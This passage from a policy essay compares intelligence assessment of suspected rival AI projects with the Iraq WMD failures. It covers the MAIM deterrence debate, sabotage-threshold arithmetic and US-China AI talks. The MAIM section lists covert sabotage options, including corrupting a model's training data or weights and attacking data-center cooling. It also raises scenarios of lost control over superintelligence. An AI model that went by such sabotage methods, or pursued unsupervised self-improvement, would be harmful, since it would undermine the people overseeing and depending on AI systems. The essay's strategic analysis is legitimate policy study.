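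Analysts can often tell whether a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch looked for parked cars, blurred fans and water vapor above the cooling towers. Thermal images might show this more directly. A commercial heat-sensing satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish details 3.5 meters across, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks its images would probably show useful patterns, though the federation has not tested this. But heat can only show that the computers are running, so analysts would still need other evidence of what they are used for.

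### What the chips are doing

Companies use the same data centers to experiment with AI models, train them and run them for customers. Training produces a model, and inference is the use of a finished one, such as answering a customer's question. Either way, an outsider sees a building full of chips giving off heat. Scher and Thiergart think that if a state was trying to deceive the observer, it would be hard to tell training from other work by measuring power use.

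Even Epoch AI's detailed site descriptions often don't establish who uses the site. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia that is "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. The main evidence that the site is used for AI training is a statement by its operator, VNET. Iraq's own declaration was similarly among the best evidence of what its aluminum tubes were for, and the CIA was wrong to dismiss it.

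Even if a government proved that a site was training a model, it would still need to know what the model was for and how capable it was likely to become. Every leading AI company trains large models, and the government would fear only some of them, such as one that could speed up weapons research.

Software makes that harder to judge. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A rival could therefore make important progress that satellites and chip counts would miss. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in larger ones, so developers who want to advance the state of the art eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

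A site can also change its work without changing its appearance, because operators only have to run different software. ChinaTalk assumes that China's training chips work in bursts. A report that a site is serving customers might be accurate in March and wrong by June.

A treaty could make an undeclared data center a violation regardless of what it was doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would then only have to show that the chips were undeclared. But as with the UN's rules for Iraq, a violation would not prove that the state was doing what its rivals feared, because an undeclared data center could be doing ordinary work.

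Companies make inaccurate statements for ordinary reasons too. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the company was being optimistic or wanted to look ahead of schedule.

Some of the reasoning about Iraq has already reappeared in discussions of Chinese AI. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a large military complex could hide work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The commentary notes that there is "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there, but adds that the Chinese Communist Party would try to conceal any. That is probably true, but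 an ordinary military complex would also show no sign of a secret program, so finding nothing should slightly lower the suspicion, even though the search was preliminary and done by a non-specialist.

### How AI compares with Iraq's programs

| | Iraq's suspected programs | A rival's AI project | Is AI easier to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A stock of anthrax could fit in a refrigerator | A leading site covers many hectares and takes a year or more to build | Yes, if the project is large |
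| Power and heat | Most chemical and biological work had no distinctive power demand | Hundreds of megawatts, with cooling to match | Yes, if the project is large |
| Supply chain | Many suppliers sold chlorine, aluminum and pumps | Few companies make advanced chips and their memory | Yes |
| Physical residue | Uranium and some chemical agents leave traces that inspectors can sample | Computing leaves no comparable residue | No |
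| Change of use | Engineers had to alter a plant or its supplies | Operators run different software | No |
| Technical progress | Analysts could estimate how long it would take to make enough uranium for a bomb | Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed | No |
| Rules | The UN had banned the weapons and required Iraq to declare its programs | No treaty bans large training runs | No |

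Uranium enrichment is the closest comparison, but nuclear work leaves traces that inspectors can find afterward, as they did at Syria's bombed reactor. If a data center finished training a dangerous model last year and now serves customers, inspectors would need its records or its staff to learn what it had done.

The advantages in the table also apply mainly to finding a site and measuring it. They are much less help in discovering its purpose.

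### Testing the signs on a suspected site

As with Iraq's tanker trucks, a sign is weaker evidence the more common it is at ordinary sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers larger than 10 MW, so hundreds of ordinary data centers are comparable to a suspicious site.

In a hypothetical example, a rival has 300 large data centers, three of which house a secret project that its neighbor fears. Analysts narrow the list by checking for one sign after another.

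| Sites that remain on the list | Hidden projects | Ordinary sites | Chance that a site on the list hides a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large data centers | 3 | 297 | 1 percent |
| Those with enough cooling for AI chips | 3 | 97 | 3 percent |
| Those that also have no publicly known user | 3 | 47 | 6 percent |
| Those that also have military guards | 3 | 12 | 20 percent |

Four in five sites that show every sign of a hidden project are innocent, even though all three hidden projects show every sign too. Innocent sites can show these signs because ordinary companies keep their customers secret and armies use computers for logistics and payroll.

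A rarer sign would help more. Suppose the analysts learn that several of the country's best AI researchers have moved to towns near some of these 15 sites. If researchers have moved near two hidden projects and only one ordinary site, the chance that a site with this sign hides a project rises to 67 percent.

These percentages depend on the assumption that three hidden projects exist. If the rival has none, the same search will still find 12 guarded sites with heavy cooling and no known user, and AI researchers will have moved near one of them.

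## Deciding whether to strike a suspected AI project

Suppose analysts report a 20 percent chance that a guarded data center houses the AI project their government fears. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), argues that governments in that position are likely to act.

### What MAIM says states would do

Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it is finished, and they think this threat will deter states from seeking dominance. They believe this form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured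 AI Malfunction (MAIM), already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

They list the possible actions as an escalation ladder:

1. Spies read AI developers' messages and break into their phones.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
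4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data center.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary". It also says a state probably could not protect a leading project by burying it, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

States would have to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest starting with espionage and then moving to inspections, which states could demand by threatening sabotage. Later, AI inspectors might examine a site's code and report only whether the site complied. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

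But they also write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival *believes* the project poses an unacceptable risk. Iraq would have met that condition in 2003, because the United States wrongly believed it had a nuclear program.

### The critics and the reply

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would both raise false alarms and overlook real advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that mattered more than the chips.

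Arnold thinks chips and data centers are poor measures of progress by themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it released a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. He also expects progress to come in spurts that outpace intelligence collection, and to be spread across many laboratories. Espionage could make matters worse, because a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A government that suspected a breakthrough might attack without waiting for better evidence, and its rival, expecting this, might attack first.

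Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state can slowly pass any limit its rivals set. Attackers can't be sure of success either, since the victim can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere. The threat of retaliation may also deter them. The United States, for example, said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

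Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research organization, raise a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival, because giving up a project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and answer that the rival would still have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down.

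They reply to Arnold that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They think agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the danger. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also point out that deterrence can work without a precise red line, since nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to trigger nuclear retaliation.

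Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not improve anyone's intelligence, but this does not answer Arnold's objection that a state might attack the wrong target. They compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, but conditions in Iran were much more favorable because inspectors were regularly visiting its main enrichment plants before the strikes.

### Whether states would really attack

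Several writers doubt that governments would strike a suspected AI project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that superintelligence is still theoretical and that officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. Rendall et al. also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity, citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, among others.

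They don't rule it out, however. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves rapidly. The decision to attack would then depend on the kind of evidence that Arnold thinks agencies will struggle to get.

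Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that the United States is ahead and China is deciding whether to attack. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome that could lead to a major war.

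A state leading in AI might also reduce the risk by reassuring its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The United States could make public promises that would damage it if broken, or take steps that would make such an attack difficult or impossible.

Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles to reassuring rivals. A penalty that seems large today might mean little to a country that AI had made dominant, and later leaders might not share the intentions of those who made the promise. They think reassurance would be hard if American dominance were certain, but easier if rivals doubted that AI could bring such dominance, that the United States would achieve it, or that the United States would use it against them.

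Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

### The threshold for sabotage and for a strike

The strike formula from the Iraq case also applies here. The threshold is the cost divided by the product of the chance of success and the loss. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the loss of 100.

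| Action | Probability needed if it succeeds half the time | Probability needed if it succeeds one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage costing 1 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| An attack that risks retaliation, costing 20 | 40 percent | Never worthwhile |

The first column seems to show that, at 20 percent, the government should sabotage the guarded data center but not bomb it.

That conclusion is too quick, because 20 percent is only the chance that the project exists, and the project must also lead to the loss of 100. Suppose a real project has an even chance of giving the rival a decisive advantage, and the rival then has a one-in-four chance of using it to destroy the other state's independence. Only one real project in eight would cause the loss, so the relevant probability is 2.5 percent. Sabotage is still just worthwhile at that probability. If the rival's assurances halved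 the one-in-four chance, the probability would fall to 1.25 percent, and even covert sabotage would no longer be worthwhile.

A government that skipped this step could do a lot of damage. In the earlier example of 300 data centers, the 100 with enough cooling for AI each had a 3 percent chance of hiding a dangerous project, which is above the 2 percent threshold. Following the formula would seem to mean sabotaging all 100, including 97 innocent ones.

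The cost would stay at 1 only while the sabotage remained secret, and somebody would notice long before the hundredth operation. If a single operation has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, and discovery leads to retaliation costing 50, its expected cost is 6 and the threshold rises to 12 percent.

### Which Iraqi errors would carry over

The comparisons that follow are inferences from the Iraqi record, not findings about AI, and some are firmer than others.

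The error of overcorrecting after a surprise would carry over almost unchanged to suspected AI projects. DeepSeek's model surprised senior officials in two American administrations, according to a passage from The Cipher Brief that AI Frontiers quotes. That was a good reason to think that Chinese laboratories could do more with fewer chips than Washington had assumed, but it isn't evidence of what a particular building is for. An analyst who became more suspicious in general after DeepSeek, and then also treated every new chip order as more alarming because of DeepSeek, would be counting the surprise twice, as analysts did with the discovery of 1991.

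**Relying on one source.** An agency could measure a large suspected AI site without trusting anyone's word, but it would probably need an informant or stolen messages to learn the site's purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unknown flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

Such a breach could yield thousands of messages. They would be better evidence than Curveball's story, because engineers writing to one another are not trying to please a foreign intelligence service. But if the messages all came from one team, they might repeat that team's exaggerations, and if the rival discovered the breach, it could plant false messages. In either case, the number of messages would be as misleading as Curveball's hundred reports.

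The error most likely to recur is reading possible use as intended use. Iraq's aluminum tubes had dimensions that matched a known rocket, but AI chips may offer no equivalent clue to their intended use.

Making recursion the red line would help only a little. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. One would therefore expect to find evidence of AI doing AI research at any leading laboratory. Recursion would differ in having almost no human direction, which is very hard to establish from outside.

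Before the Iraq war, analysts took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to the same reasoning when they say that if a rival protects its project against attack and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiations, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

But a state with an ordinary project would also protect it if its rivals were threatening sabotage. Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and nine in ten dangerous projects are fortified. If only one in ten ordinary projects were fortified, seeing fortifications would raise the probability of danger to 69 percent. If threats of sabotage increased that to six in ten, seeing fortifications would raise the probability only to 27 percent. The threat that MAIM depends on would thus make one of its warning signs much less informative.

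Wildeford and Delaney, for example, say the United States could respond to MAIM by fortifying its data centers and making the state of its AI development hard to understand. A Chinese analyst could easily take this for a bid for dominance. Refusing to negotiate is a stronger sign of such a bid, but a state may also refuse because it wants to protect commercial secrets or avoid showing an enemy where to strike.

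Officials who make up their minds before seeing an estimate may ignore evidence against their view, as Bush ignored the IAEA's accurate reassurance about Iraq. With AI, this error seems more likely for now to prevent a strike than to cause one, because officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction may ignore an accurate warning. That could change if a government adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a policy of deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. The government would have to convince rivals that it would carry out its threat, and officials who had promised to act might find it embarrassing to accept an estimate that gave them no reason to. Hendrycks and Khoja partly avoid this problem by recommending some ambiguity about what would trigger an attack.

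### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike Iraq, China could retaliate against American cities. North Korea is therefore a better comparison for a physical attack, since its ability to do harm in return helped protect it. In the example above, a strike can prevent an expected loss of at most 50. If the strike would itself cause a larger loss, no estimate could justify it, even one that was certainly correct. Better intelligence would then matter mainly for decisions about sabotage.

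Covert sabotage had no equivalent in the debate about Iraq, where the choice was mostly between inspections and invasion. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges. A less drastic option could prevent a war. But governments also need less evidence to use it, so it would probably lead to more attacks on innocent projects, though each would do much less harm than the invasion did.

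The United States also had more time to decide about Iraq than it may have with an AI project. In March 2003 the inspectors wanted a few more months, and the United States had little to fear from Iraq in the meantime. Hendrycks and Khoja cite another critic, David Abecassis, who thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. If it does, an agency would have no time to ask a second team to argue the opposite case, as American officials did over the Syrian reactor. If it takes many months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, agencies could still wait for better evidence. They could also decide in advance which observations would change their minds.

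No body comparable to UNMOVIC or the IAEA has the right to enter an American or Chinese data center.

The last difference, and perhaps the most serious, is that the attacker might never learn whether the project was dangerous. The invasion exposed the error about Iraq because search teams could then look anywhere in the country, but nobody would search the data center after a covert cyberattack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, so the victim might blame a software fault and start again. If nothing terrible happened, the attacker's officials could conclude that the sabotage had worked. An agency could make the same mistake for years without a Senate inquiry or a Butler review to correct it.

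This secrecy also conflicts with one of MAIM's purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But a rival that mistakes an attack for a technical fault won't know it has been warned. To make the warning clear, the attacker has to reveal what it did, and it then risks the retaliation it hoped to avoid by acting covertly.

### The American and Chinese talks

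Diplomacy could eventually lead to inspections. In September 2026 the United States and China announced talks on AI, to be held by November, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

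President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

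The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days before the summit, the United States issued new rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected to them. Reports of the summit do not describe a separate formal session of the dialogue.

An incident channel could help if a training run failed mysteriously. The victim could ask whether the other country was responsible before retaliating, although it would have little reason to believe a denial. The channel would not help either country judge what the other's data centers were for, and nothing the two governments have announced would let inspectors into them.
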